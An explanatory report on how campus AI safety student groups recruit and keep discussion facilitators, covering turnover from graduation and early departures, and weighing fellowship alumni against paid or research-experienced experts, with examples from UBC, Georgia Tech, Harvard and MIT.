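# Facilitator pipelines, turnover and knowledge loss in campus AI safety groups

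## How campus AI safety groups work and why their leaders keep leaving

A campus AI safety group is a student-run university club that teaches and discusses the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and helps its members start work on them. Most groups build their year around an introductory course, which they call a fellowship although it is unpaid. It usually consists of six to ten weekly discussions of set readings. Participants stay in the same small cohort throughout, led by a facilitator who is usually another student. Facilitators and the students who run the group tend to leave within a few terms, and others then have to learn their work. Organizers disagree about how to handle this turnover.

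### Origins and numbers

Many campus AI safety groups grew out of student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. In 2022, *AI safety university groups*, a post calling for students to start more of them, put the number of groups with substantial AI safety programs at 16 worldwide. Nearly all were effective altruism groups that ran an AI safety course alongside other activities. An update to the post gave a figure of about 30 for November 2022. By 2024, organizers put the number at about 70, and the groups were becoming more independent of effective altruism.

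The newest worldwide figure comes from Kairos, a nonprofit that funds and mentors the organizers of AI safety groups. In autumn 2025 Kairos described a network of "nearly 100" groups, and the same phrase appears in *Head of Groups*, a Kairos job advertisement with a September 2026 deadline. Growth may have slowed in between, or Kairos may not have updated its count. The 2022 and 2025 figures also may not be comparable, since the earlier one covers any club with a serious AI safety program and Kairos does not define membership of its network. Kairos directly supported a smaller number of places in autumn 2025, backing 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries.

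The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to found campus AI safety groups, reported in July 2026 that 37 of the top 100 US universities had one.

Organizers also often mention BlueDot Impact and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). BlueDot Impact writes AI safety courses that many groups adapt for their fellowships. CEA funds and advises effective altruism groups, and Kairos took over its mentoring program for AI safety organizers from a CEA team. CEA and Kairos now divide their work fairly cleanly. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) directs effective altruism groups to CEA and reserves Kairos's funding for groups that focus on AI. But both kinds of group face the same constraints from their members' timetables, and some of the clearest descriptions of turnover come from effective altruism organizers.

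### One academic year

In the northern hemisphere, organizers start work before students return. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* set a July 28 deadline for organizers who wanted funding and mentoring for autumn 2026, and the program began on August 7. At the University of Virginia, the Virginia AI Security Initiative scheduled an interest meeting with free dinner for August 26 and closed fellowship applications on September 6. Recruitment is concentrated in those few weeks because that is when students choose their clubs.

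In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe their group's first year at the University of British Columbia (UBC), 2024–25. Of the advertising methods they tried, department newsletters worked best. Booths at two club fairs brought in around 100 interested people but took a long time and often missed the most promising ones. The fellowship drew 58 applications. They accepted 32 people and sorted them by availability and rough technical knowledge into four cohorts of about six to eight. Each cohort met on campus for two hours a week in October and November. Meetings included dinner and consisted of about an hour of silent reading followed by about an hour of discussion, with no homework.

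Other groups expect participants to read at home. The format that spread in 2022 paired two and a half hours of preparation with a 90-minute discussion among four to six people. Yixiong and Parv report in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that 16 cohorts of six to eight students met at Georgia Tech in 2024–25, for 90 minutes a week over six weeks.

Cohorts shrink as the term goes on, so a stated size may be the starting size or the final one. In its review of 2025–26, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported that its technical cohorts ended at roughly 50% of their starting size and its policy cohorts at roughly 85%. Its organizers think discussion works best with five or six people, so they suggest starting technical cohorts with 10 to 12 and policy cohorts with six to eight.

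Most groups run the course again after the winter break, usually for fewer people. UBC's applications fell from 58 to 26, enough for two cohorts, and Georgia Tech's technical applications fell from 150 to 88. Groups also offer graduates of the autumn course reading groups, coding courses, speaker events or research projects. Most student groups go dormant during final exams and the summer. Some work continues (Georgia Tech had six research projects running in the summer of 2025), but the weekly meetings stop, so for about three months people have little reason to notice who won't be back in September.

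### The facilitator's job and the organizer's job

A facilitator reads the material in advance, meets with a handful of people every week to discuss it, and keeps the discussion useful. Preparation is modest when there is a ready-made course with a facilitator's guide. The facilitators of UBC's policy reading group didn't have one, and spent two to four hours each week choosing the readings and writing a session plan.

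An organizer does nearly everything else, including writing the application form, advertising, choosing participants, assigning them to cohorts, finding rooms, ordering food, collecting receipts and chasing reimbursements. Small decisions about this work can have lasting effects. Lucy and Josh chose not to register as an official UBC club, to avoid the paperwork, and then struggled to find venues all year because registered clubs can book more rooms. Organizers also meet newcomers individually. Georgia Tech's leaders together hold about four of these meetings a week.

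In a young group, one student often both runs the group and facilitates its discussions, mainly because there is nobody else. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative warns founders that they will have to lead "usually with no one beside you". The instructions in the 2022 call for new groups were for one person to create the form, publicize the course and facilitate the weekly discussions. Even groups with several organizers fill both jobs from the same people, because few undergraduates know the readings well enough to lead a discussion, and those who do are usually the ones who care enough to run the group. Josh, for example, co-founded the UBC group, built its website and facilitated in its fellowship.

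One organizer in Christchurch, New Zealand, spent approximately 150 hours setting up and teaching an eight-week course for around nine people a week, according to *I made an AI safety fellowship*. If each session took as long to prepare as it did for UBC's policy facilitators, preparation would account for only 16 to 32 of those hours. Teaching the sessions took some more, and most of the rest must have gone on building and organizing the course, though the organizer does not break the total down.

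Larger groups divide the roles among more people. UBC's leadership grew from four people to 12 within the year, and each program got its own lead. Georgia Tech gives logistics to newer organizers so that its research and policy leads don't have to handle finance spreadsheets. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes a term in 2022 when several organizers worked mostly full-time on the two groups. Few groups have that much labor, and if one student is both organizer and facilitator, the group has to fill both roles when that student leaves.

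### Why they leave

Graduation is the one cause of turnover that groups can't prevent. In *Student groups should prioritize succession planning*, a Yale organizer writing about effective altruism groups estimated that roughly 25% of all potential members leave every year. That is about what a four-year degree would produce, since a quarter of students graduate each year if classes are equal in size. The estimate describes the pool from which a group recruits and is not a measured departure rate for facilitators or organizers.

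The rate is probably higher for leaders, since few students lead anything in their first year. If a group recruits the same number of organizers every year, and they all serve from the start of their second year until graduation, a third of them leave each summer. If they start in their third year, half leave. A new group's organizers may all be in the same year. Both of UBC's founders were in their final year when they started, so they had to find successors within months of holding their first event.

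The year a student joins therefore matters a great deal. The table below assumes two terms a year, a fellowship that takes up the first term, and no time away from campus.

| When the student takes the autumn fellowship | Terms left to facilitate or organize |
|---|---|
| First year of a four-year degree | 7 |
| Second year | 5 |
| Third year | 3 |
| Fourth year | 1 |
| First year of a two-year master's | 3 |
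| Second year of a two-year master's | 1 |
| One-year master's | 1 |

A master's student can give the group as many terms as a third-year undergraduate only by joining in the first weeks of a two-year degree. One who joins a term later has two terms to give, and a student on a one-year degree has one. These are upper limits, because theses and job applications fill students' last terms.

Master's students made up 31% of the people the Georgia Tech group accepted in 2025–26 (52 of about 169, across both terms and both of its courses). Another 70 were undergraduates, but the group did not publish their years of study, so outsiders can't work out how many terms that intake had left. A year earlier, Yixiong and Parv had recommended recruiting first-years, partly because a convert brings "a few more years of organizing manpower", and graduate students, because they are better qualified and less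 likely to drop away. For 2025–26 they planned to advertise less to undergraduates and put more effort into graduate students, largely because they expected powerful AI soon and wanted people who could contribute at once. That choice is defensible, but a group that makes it will probably have to replace its people more often.

Leaders are also sometimes away for part of the year. A student who goes on exchange for a term can't facilitate until they return. Lucy spent UBC's second term of their final year in London on the Pivotal Fellowship, a full-time AI safety program. Exams make everyone busy at once. UBC's organizers ran a small hackathon without mentors in the week before finals, and two people came. Summer is the longest gap. A student who stops taking part in May, or takes a job that leaves no evenings free, may not tell anyone until the group needs facilitators in September.

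Other students leave because the group succeeded in drawing them into AI safety. Parv helped write Georgia Tech's account of 2024–25, then went through the Astra fellowship and became chief of staff at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. A University of Chicago organizer, commenting on that account, knew of three students there who had dropped out of college over the urgency of AI risk. Kairos (2026) thinks these exits now happen faster. When it began, it estimated that its most promising people needed one to three years to reach useful work in the field. It now estimates around five to nine months, and one reason it gives is that more people take large risks, including leaving university early.

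The estimate covers only the organizers Kairos judges to be in about the top 30% of its program, and Kairos has not said how many of them dropped out. Still, five to nine months is about one academic year. A strong second-year who finishes the fellowship in December has five terms left before graduating and might spend one or two of them with the group. Organizers have little reason to object, since the group exists to send people into such work.

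### What goes when they go

"Losing a leader" covers losses that need different remedies, and a group can suffer one without the others.

The most obvious loss is hours of work. UBC lost most of a co-founder's time when Lucy went to London in the middle of the year, but Lucy stayed on the team and could still answer messages, so the group kept access to what Lucy knew. Other organizers took over the duties, and each program had a lead. The founders say this worked because most of the team were organized and needed little oversight. A group can fix a shortage of hours by adding people, even if they aren't experts.

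Facilitation skill is harder to replace by adding people. A group can have many volunteers but nobody able to lead strangers through a technical discussion. UBC's team wanted to run an introductory course on AI governance but had no facilitators for it, so it ran a drop-in reading group instead, which averaged around five people a session. A course can also continue on schedule after an experienced facilitator graduates and a beginner takes over, but the group may not be able to tell from attendance records whether the discussions got worse.

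When leaders leave, the loss that outsiders see least is knowledge. Groups can lose documents, such as session plans, budgets and checklists, and contacts, such as the member of staff who runs the computer science newsletter or a professor who will lend a room. They can also lose passwords. Kairos asks organizers who apply with a university email address for another one that they are likely to keep after they graduate. Leaders also take with them their judgment about which applicants will stay involved and how much a team can take on in one term. The Yale organizer thought some of this judgment depended so much on experience that explaining it to a successor would not be useful, though written guides and checklists could save the successor time on the rest.

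The University of Pennsylvania's AI safety group was quite active until late 2024 but then lapsed, and in July 2026 Penn was on the Seeding Initiative's list of priority universities for a new group. In August 2026, two students about to start their second year announced in *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* (Hazem and galchen2, 2026) that they were restarting the group. They reported having two mentors and a place in Kairos's program. They were still looking for people to facilitate a fellowship, especially one on policy, and trying to regain access to the old group's email, Slack workspace, club page and data.

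## The case for turning fellowship alumni into facilitators

A group that has just finished a fellowship has people who know the course because they have taken it, which the students restarting Penn's group lacked. Some organizers think these alumni should lead the next cohorts. Alumni have already seen the readings and at least one way of discussing them, they live near campus, and most will facilitate for little or no pay. Leading a cohort also gives them a role in the group after the course ends and makes them go through the material again.

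### The first round, in 2021

The course on which many campus fellowships draw began by training people to pass it on. In late 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that met to discuss papers. Keen newcomers lacked the background to follow and tended not to come back. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to put together a structured reading list, which became AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.)

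Before opening the course to beginners, the organizers, from the effective altruism group in Cambridge, invited leaders of AI safety groups around the world to take it, partly to test the readings and partly so that they could facilitate later rounds. Ten signed up and met for seven weeks between January and March 2021 in two cohorts of five, one led by Ngo and the other by Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher.

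If each of the ten led one cohort of five, 50 more people could take the course without using any more of the two researchers' time. About 260 people applied for the second round in summer 2021, though one organizer had expected around 50. The program accepted 168 of them into 33 cohorts. Even if all ten leaders had returned to lead one cohort each, they would have covered less than a third of the cohorts. The organizers found 28 facilitators, five of whom led two cohorts. For the third round, they expected a shortage of facilitators with relevant expertise and offered an optional £800 stipend.

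A campus group rarely needs 33 cohorts. UBC needed four at most, so ten willing alumni would have been plenty. The first round in 2021 is a good model for training willing leaders quickly, but its participants were already running groups, so it is poor evidence of how many ordinary participants would volunteer.

The second round gives more information about how qualified a facilitator has to be. The organizers roughly graded the technical backgrounds of the 28 facilitators. They put 11 at the level of a computer science undergraduate, and only four had a machine learning PhD or worked in the field professionally. All had read about AI safety before, but some had never facilitated anything. About 71% of participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, but this figure isn't broken down by facilitator.

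### What alumni offer

Having taken the course helps a facilitator most when a participant is confused. In the summer of 2022, Ninell ran a reading group in Berkeley on AGI Safety Fundamentals that drew interest from more than 20 people. Ninell and Karan, an attendee who became co-organizer, each facilitated a small group while taking the course for the first time. The conversations ranged freely, but people felt less sure of themselves and more of their questions went unanswered. Ninell advises finding facilitators who have done the course if possible, and going ahead without them if not. In 2022, *AI safety university groups* described facilitating as fairly straightforward for someone who knew the readings and had the facilitator's guide.

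Alumni may not know the course well, though. At Georgia Tech in 2025–26, some fellows were extremely engaged, but many stopped attending or doing the readings. Courses also change. Ngo revised the curriculum heavily between the first two rounds, and Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative is changing its own to spend more time on strategy and on why AI safety matters, and less on technical papers. An alumnus who returns after a year may have to lead sessions they never attended, but they will still need less preparation than someone new to the subject.

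Alumni are also cheaper than outside experts. BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator*, a job advertisement, offers $250 a session to people whose knowledge goes well beyond the curriculum. At that rate, the 96 sessions of Georgia Tech's 2024–25 fellowship would have cost $24,000. Some student facilitators are paid too, and Yixiong and Parv think a stipend is worthwhile if it attracts qualified people.

A group that can't find facilitators on campus can look for them online. *AI safety university groups* suggested recruiting virtual facilitators from the hundreds of people who had taken the course elsewhere. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) runs a shared course in which local groups pool their facilitators, so a group that supplies too few can borrow some, according to ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer local organizer sign-ups open* (2025). These facilitators are also alumni, but of other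 groups. Georgia Tech, however, now prioritizes in-person cohorts because it finds engagement easier to maintain in them. It plans to have an organizer take each cohort to a coffee shop between the second and third sessions, which someone working remotely couldn't do.

Groups also lose applicants when they have too few facilitators. Northwestern University's group wrote on its *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* page that a shortage of experienced facilitators kept it from accepting more people. It again called experienced facilitators "a real bottleneck" for its *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship*. Georgia Tech's group missed out on several strong applicants in autumn 2025 because it lacked capacity, although the limit may have been rooms or organizers' time rather than facilitators. People gain experience by facilitating, so a group that accepts only experienced facilitators depends on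 somebody else to train them.

One argument for turning alumni into facilitators is that it keeps them involved, since most groups have little else to offer someone who has just finished the fellowship. Georgia Tech's group has tried hard to find research for its fellowship graduates. Its organizers mentored six projects themselves and expect two to produce something publishable, both well behind schedule. They also had graduates pick mentors from the listings of SPAR, a part-time program that pairs newcomers with researchers, then propose ideas and try them out for a week or two. Nobody continued independently. Of about 40 people who joined the group's self-study cohorts for a technical course, only two still work with the group. UBC's founders tried twice to get fellows to do short projects, but drew little interest.

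A graduate of the autumn course can start facilitating in January, without the mentor that research requires or the research skills that a six-week reading course doesn't teach. Organizers at Harvard in 2022 set a high bar for facilitators, nearly all of whom were PhD students or people working full-time on AI safety. That left the group's full members with little to do apart from weekly meetings and a retreat at the end of term, since most were too busy for its research program. The organizers later thought they had put too little into activities for members. Letting some members lead cohorts would have given them more to do, though they might not have stayed in the group any longer.

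### From participant to facilitator

An organizer who wants to turn participants into facilitators can combine practices that various programs already use. Georgia Tech has written the most about bringing new people in, but it designed most of its steps for organizers.

The search can begin while the fellowship is still running. Georgia Tech's organizers look for people who have done something impressive in their own field, think clearly, change their plans when the evidence changes, and do reliable work. These are signs of a promising organizer or researcher, but weak evidence that someone can lead a discussion. Yixiong and Parv recommend facilitators who know a lot about AI safety and are easy to get along with, because fellows named those traits as the most useful.

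Organizers can see both traits if participants do some of the facilitator's work. In the Berkeley reading group, members took a different role each week. One brought a question or two for discussion, for example, and another summarized the first reading in three to five minutes. Facilitators in the second round of AGI Safety Fundamentals went further and had each participant choose a week, summarize its readings and chair the discussion. They meant this as a way to teach, but it also helps show who might facilitate well, because by the end of the course the facilitator has watched every participant do the job once.

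The next step is to invite alumni to help, as Georgia Tech does each semester when it sends a call for organizers to promising graduates of the fellowship. Yixiong and Parv estimate that more than 90% of its organizers and engaged members have taken the fellowship. In *How we held a successful 1st introductory EA fellowship*, Javier describes something similar at an effective altruism group in the Philippines in 2021, where five fellows joined the executive board. Neither example is about recruiting facilitators specifically.

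A call is easy to ignore, so Georgia Tech also relies on individual meetings, where organizers tell people they would be good at the work. Yixiong brought Parv in as an organizer over the week after they had dinner together. ENAIS also expects its local organizers to meet engaged participants individually after the course. At UBC, only one participant from the autumn course wanted to facilitate in the spring, fewer than the founders had hoped. Lucy and Josh now advise organizers to approach their most engaged members one by one, although the advice is about finding successors to run the group.

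Graduate students may find leading a program more attractive than attending one. *AI safety university organizing*, which collects the views of organizers from 13 groups, reports that most found graduate students hard to attract. Some thought the best way to attract them was to offer them a position, such as running a fellowship or a reading group.

Next, Georgia Tech puts a batch of would-be organizers through a two-week trial of real work and keeps those who meet its standard. The organizers watch how quickly people respond and finish tasks, how conscientious they are, and whether they get along with the team and put in the hours. This trial suits people who will handle logistics, but a student who responds quickly may still be unable to get a shy first-year to speak.

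Programs outside universities do test facilitators. CEA runs free online courses, called Virtual Programs, with cohorts of three to eight people. According to *Facilitating Virtual Programs*, applicants fill in a form, then complete a trial task and a recorded interview, which together take at most 70 minutes. A live interview follows, but CEA usually skips it if it already has enough information. A campus group can run a more realistic test by asking the candidate to lead half an hour of an ordinary session while the usual facilitator sits in.

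After that, the newcomer can share a cohort with an experienced facilitator. Georgia Tech pairs each new team member with an experienced organizer, and the two meet for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. The group uses this to bring in organizers, but it would suit facilitators just as well, since 15 minutes is enough to go over a recent discussion. Campus groups have written much less about sharing a cohort. The Christchurch organizer had found a co-facilitator for the second run of the course. Northwestern listed two facilitators for the same weekly slot and room in spring 2025, and three in winter 2026. They may have led one discussion together or split the room into smaller groups.

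Facilitators can also practice on each other before term starts. In *Group discussion facilitator training guide*, Jessica describes a training for about 100 facilitators of CEA's Virtual Programs, where a lack of skilled moderators had held back large courses. Half of the main session was role-play. One trainee moderated a discussion while the others played difficult participants, and then they all talked about how it had gone. Four minutes for each part worked best. Of the 82 people who said what they had found most valuable, 80 named the role-play, but nobody checked whether trainees moderated better afterwards. The exercise takes less than an hour and only four or five people, so even a small group can run it. A handout probably won't work as well, since several trainees asked for a written version of the advice after Jessica had already sent them one.

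Finally, the new facilitator leads a cohort alone. The organizers of the 2021 summer round matched participants with facilitators by ranking both on technical skill, knowledge of AI safety and career stage. A campus group could similarly give a first-time facilitator the cohort with the least technical background. The 2021 organizers also thought afterwards that they should have named backup facilitators in advance. An alumnus who isn't ready to lead a whole course could start by standing in for absent facilitators.

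Some students don't have time for the whole route. A third-year undergraduate who co-facilitates for one term after the autumn fellowship still has two terms to lead alone, but a student on a one-year master's would graduate before leading a cohort. The group has to shorten the route for that student, who might do a trial in December, co-facilitate two or three sessions in the new year, and lead the rest of the spring course alone.

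### What facilitators spend and gain

The best figures on how much time facilitating takes come from online programs, which have to tell applicants what to expect. *Why facilitate?* is an older recruitment page for AI Safety Fundamentals, a course that grew out of the 2021 rounds and that BlueDot Impact later ran. AI Safety, Ethics and Society is a course from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

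| Program | Stated time for one cohort | Pay for one cohort |
|---|---|---|
| *Facilitating Virtual Programs* | 2.5 to 4 hours a week, for 8 weeks in the introductory course | Depends on location and career stage; about $848 for a professional in Oxford |
| AI Safety Fundamentals | About 5 hours a week for 14 weeks, including training and projects | £1,180 |
| AI Safety, Ethics and Society | About 5 hours a week for 12 weeks, including projects | $1,500 |

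The 14 weeks at AI Safety Fundamentals would come to 70 hours. But the organizers also estimated from earlier facilitators' reports that the pay worked out at £27 to £40 an hour, which implies only 30 to 44 hours. The lower estimate is more plausible because the project weeks were lighter. Campus facilitators usually have no project phase to supervise, so CEA's figures are the closest guide. They imply 20 to 32 hours for an eight-week course.

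The Christchurch organizer had no local course to inherit, which helps explain the 150 hours. The organizer adapted BlueDot's materials into weekly slides, meant to guide conversation rather than lecture, and wished the slides had existed at the start. Most attendees heard about the course through the university's computer science society. The effective altruism group contributed some money, and a regional AI safety organization gave marketing advice.

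The organizer also learned what to change. Many participants had joined out of a general interest in AI, and BlueDot's readings included too little on why safety mattered, so the next run will probably open with a week on that. Participants kept to their own friends and were reluctant to share opinions they weren't sure of. The organizer thought an early pizza evening and more encouragement to risk being wrong might have helped. An alumnus of the course would already know much of this and, with the slides, could probably run the course again in a fraction of the time.

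The Christchurch organizer reported learning a great deal from teaching and called the course the highest-impact thing they had done that year. They had not felt ready to start and advised others to start anyway. Facilitators in the summer 2021 round also said they enjoyed the work and understood the readings better for it, but only 15 of the 28 filled in the feedback form. AI Safety Fundamentals told applicants that most facilitators learned a lot even though they already knew the subject, but this is weaker evidence because the organization was trying to recruit them.

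Justice, a computer science PhD student who led UBC's technical upskilling program, says it took less time than the alternative, an ordinary teaching assistant job, and offered more review of the practical fundamentals. UBC's policy facilitators got a similar benefit by often choosing readings on subjects that interested them.

### Able researchers and poor teachers

The most able alumni may prefer research to facilitating. Justice advises AI safety researchers to choose research. Lucy and Josh agree that organizing a group isn't the most efficient use of an experienced researcher's time, though they recommend it to people who are new to the field or want to learn by teaching. If the best fellows follow this advice, the group has to choose its facilitators from the rest.

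Most alumni, though, can't move into research yet. Georgia Tech finds that its graduates generally fall short of the standard for programs like MATS, a competitive AI safety research fellowship. A University of Chicago organizer, commenting on Yixiong and Parv's account, thought that even an impressive first-year without research experience had a fairly low chance of getting into SPAR. These students will spend months building their skills, and they can facilitate for three or four hours a week alongside that. Even Justice thought that a researcher could reasonably give up a Saturday to facilitate if the following week's research didn't suffer.

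Facilitating does compete with research for time. Participants and organizers gave lack of time as the main reason for the trouble with Georgia Tech's research projects, and a student who leads a cohort has less time for research. A group probably shouldn't press someone who already has a good research position to facilitate a whole cohort, but it can ask them to lead a single evening. *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, the plan for a student-led reading group, lists PhD students as guest facilitators, so an alumnus could lead most weeks and a researcher could lead the hardest one.

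The other danger is that a group makes someone a facilitator in order to keep them. A student who would stay for the title may not teach well, and a good teacher may have been planning to stay anyway. One unsuitable appointment can spoil six weeks for six or eight participants, including some who might have facilitated the following year.

Groups can reduce this risk by offering other jobs. A committed alumnus who can't lead a discussion may be very good at arranging speakers or handling applications, and Georgia Tech treats good operations work as a strong sign of a capable organizer. A trial session and a shared cohort also reveal problems while an experienced facilitator is still present, and they let the newcomer step back without abandoning a cohort halfway through.

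But a trial is only useful for choosing people if the group has enough candidates to turn someone down. In its second term, UBC had two cohorts to staff and one volunteer from the first term. With so few candidates, organizers have to train the volunteer they have, lead more cohorts themselves or accept fewer participants.

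## The case for choosing facilitators for their expertise

Some organizers would rather give a cohort to someone who has worked on AI safety than to someone who has just taken a course on it. They look for facilitators among PhD students and professional researchers, and some are willing to pay them.

### What an expert adds

Newcomers ask hard questions early. A participant who reads that an AI model might behave well in training and badly afterwards will want to know whether anyone has seen this happen, how the experiment worked and whether later work contradicted it. A facilitator who knows only the set readings will soon be unable to answer. The people who ask such questions often have strong technical backgrounds, so a group most wants to keep them, but they also have many other ways to spend their time. If their facilitator keeps saying "I don't know", they may decide that the field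 has no answers.

An expert can also push back on what participants say, and BlueDot Impact wants facilitators who can challenge participants "who may themselves become leaders in the field". Experts also have contacts in the field. The organizers of the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) report that newer students often said conversations with professionals were highly important to getting more involved. A participant whose facilitator is a researcher has such a conversation every week.

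A facilitator's credibility matters more with some audiences than with others. In 2022 the Harvard and MIT organizers advertised in advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and presented AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem. Their participants included graduate students and postdocs. A second-year undergraduate would have had trouble leading a group with them in it, however well the undergraduate knew the readings.

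### Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022

The two groups grew in three months out of a single weekly meeting where about 15 students read papers together. Their introductory fellowship drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130 in 13 reading groups. The organizers extended the AGI Safety Fundamentals course from seven 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour ones, and participants did all the reading during the meetings.

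All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic. Most were PhD students, and others had finished their doctorates or worked full-time as researchers. The organizers think they found such good facilitators partly because they confirmed most of them over the summer. They believe these facilitators improved the teaching and discussions and gave the programs "substantial credibility and professionalism".

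Expert facilitators didn't prevent heavy losses. About 60 of the 130 participants, or four to five per group, were still attending when the organizers wrote their account shortly before the course ended. Georgia Tech's technical cohorts also ended at about half their starting size in 2025–26. But its course had been only six weeks long the year before, so keeping nearly half through a longer course may be the better result.

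Fourteen of the 15 people who started the two weekly governance fellowships were still coming. Their facilitators met the same research standard as those in the technical groups, so something else probably explains the gap in retention. One commenter guessed that the governance participants were already interested in the subject, and wondered whether ten people was too many for a technical group. The organizers noticed a problem with the order of the readings: many fellows' favorite material was recent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left.

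Attrition was significantly higher at MIT than at Harvard, although the organizers gave no separate figures. They suggested four possible causes:

- MIT's group had no office, so its meetings were scattered across classrooms.
- Its programs started later in the term.
- Fewer friends took part together.
- MIT students may dislike the reading group format.

None of these concerns the facilitators. A good facilitator probably can't make up for a late start and an inconvenient room.

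The facilitators' part in what went well is also hard to separate from the organizers' other work. More than a dozen organizers each gave over ten hours a week. They served food, printed the readings, opened an office at Harvard and ran two retreats for a total of 85 people. No comparable cohorts had ordinary alumni as facilitators, so the organizers' belief that expertise improved the discussions rests on their own impressions.

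The high bar also kept established members from leading cohorts. When a student starting a group at the University of Southern California (USC) asked what graduates of the fellowship should do next, one of the Harvard organizers replied that facilitating wasn't an option for most of them, "thanks to our wealth of over-qualified facilitators". Members had little else to do, because the research program started only in late October, too late for most students to do much, and MIT's group neglected advanced meetings until late in the term. The bar for facilitators was only one reason for this, but letting members facilitate would have been the easiest remedy.

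### Who leads these courses in 2026

Both groups still want facilitators with research experience, but now describe these facilitators as members of the group. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, "top MAIA members with experience in AI safety research" lead its eight-week introductory course. In autumn and spring, two facilitators share a section of about ten fellows. In summer the course moves online, with one facilitator for around six. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes the summer facilitators as "experienced TAs", or teaching assistants. The group separately hires teaching assistants for ARENA, a programming course that prepares people for technical safety research. It has not said whether it pays facilitators of the introductory course.

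Harvard's group, now called AISST, draws its facilitators from members with research experience in AI safety, including graduate students and upper-year undergraduates, according to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* page. The page invited applications for spring 2026, but parts of it are older (its list of past courses stops at autumn 2023), so the staffing may have changed. If it hasn't, Harvard now relies less on PhD students and professionals than it did in 2022.

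At these two universities, the experts and the alumni who could facilitate may now often be the same people. MIT's group expects membership applicants to have finished the introductory course or have equivalent experience, so many of its facilitators are probably alumni who did some research before returning to teach.

Few groups can wait for that to happen. Thirteen sections with two facilitators each, for example, would need 26 people with research experience. MIT AI Alignment has more than 300 active members, and its members and alumni have written 43 papers. Members get computing power for their research and an office open at all hours. The group receives money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, and according to *About MAIA*, it has a parent organization that also supports Harvard's group.

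### Paying for expertise

A group without that many researchers can offer money. In early 2022, AGI Safety Fundamentals offered facilitators an optional £800 for about four hours a week over eight weeks, or about £25 an hour. In their call for facilitators, the organizers asked for people who already knew at least half of the readings or concepts and could summarize them for others. They didn't ask for facilitation experience, since they offered training and a weekly guide with discussion prompts. They were paying for knowledge of the field, which takes much longer to acquire than the basics of leading a discussion.

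Later versions of the course had stricter requirements for facilitators. AI Safety Fundamentals required them to have worked in a relevant area, such as machine learning research or public policy, and then gave them two weeks of facilitation training. BlueDot Impact now asks for experience in research, governance or building up the field. It pays $50 an hour, assuming three hours of preparation and two of discussion for each session, and doesn't want people who see the job as "low-effort passive income". None of these programs has published how many qualified people applied at each rate, so it is unclear how much of this expertise the pay attracted.

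Yixiong and Parv favor paying to attract campus facilitators who are both knowledgeable and affable. They based those criteria on feedback from fellows, who can judge only the facilitators they have met. They don't say how many fellows responded or how large the stipend should be. Affability is still a sensible addition to expertise, because an expert who makes people feel stupid will lose participants too, and a group that hires on publications alone won't see the problem until the course has started.

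The cost of paying facilitators depends on how many cohorts each one leads. BlueDot pays $250 a session for a facilitator's first cohort and $150 a session for each additional one. At those rates, Georgia Tech's 2024–25 fellowship would have cost $19,200 instead of $24,000 if eight people had each led two cohorts at once.

BlueDot Impact (2026) offers to pay its normal rate to people who run an official BlueDot cohort where they live, if they have facilitated for BlueDot before or know the field deeply. Participants must apply through BlueDot, and the cohort can't go ahead if too few of them meet BlueDot's standard. A campus group that takes this offer saves money but gives up control over who gets in, and it must already have an expert nearby.

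### A PhD student at UBC

UBC did have one in Justice, who led its technical upskilling program and studies how to simulate rare events in safety-critical systems. Justice had also been through MATS and had time to work through the ARENA curriculum before the program began. The group accepted 15 of 26 applicants, and the participants met on Thursday evenings from five to nine for seven weeks.

In an interview with Lucy and Josh, Justice said this background "definitely helped a lot" with answering questions, giving advice and explaining the wider context. But Justice didn't think a facilitator had to be an active machine learning researcher, and thought someone who had completed the exercises and knew PyTorch, the programming library they use, should be able to do it. This is a much less demanding requirement than Harvard's in 2022, though Justice would have met both. Few people dropped out,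 which Justice attributed mostly to luck and the free dinners.

The program was also lucky to get Justice, who would ideally have been paid to do AI safety research but had been turned down for a grant. If other researchers follow Justice's advice to put research first, groups will mostly get experts who are between opportunities or have a day to spare, and can lose them as soon as a grant comes through.

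### Where experts are scarce

Most groups have less choice than Harvard's. The USC organizer had nobody with the research experience of Harvard's PhD students, and the Harvard organizer who recommended activities for fellowship graduates wasn't sure how the advice would apply at USC. At Georgia Tech, a large technical university, Yixiong and Parv found no professors actively interested in AI safety and struggled for a long time to find qualified research mentors. Lucy and Josh knew of no significant AI safety organization in Vancouver or elsewhere in western Canada. A stipend can persuade a busy expert to spend an evening on campus, but it can't help much if no expert is nearby.

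The best reply to this objection is that nearly every research university has graduate students, many of whom already have the technical background. Yixiong and Parv estimate that a good first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, whereas most graduate students only have to redirect their research. A machine learning PhD student who spends a term on the safety literature could therefore be ready to facilitate long before an equally enthusiastic first-year.

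Experts also leave, because researchers change jobs and PhD students graduate or get too busy with their theses. But a student who takes the fellowship in the first term of a five-year PhD has nine terms left, compared with seven for a first-year undergraduate on a four-year degree. The people who know the most about AI safety also have the most chances to leave for a job in it. No group has published how long its graduate facilitators stay, so these term counts are only upper limits.

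The objection that outside experts don't train successors is harder to answer. When a visiting researcher stops coming, the group has the same vacancy as before and less money, and its own members have had no practice facilitating. A group can reduce this problem by having the researcher lead a cohort with a promising alumnus, though this takes up a second person's evenings. Or it can save its experts for the cohorts with the strongest technical backgrounds and let alumni lead the rest.

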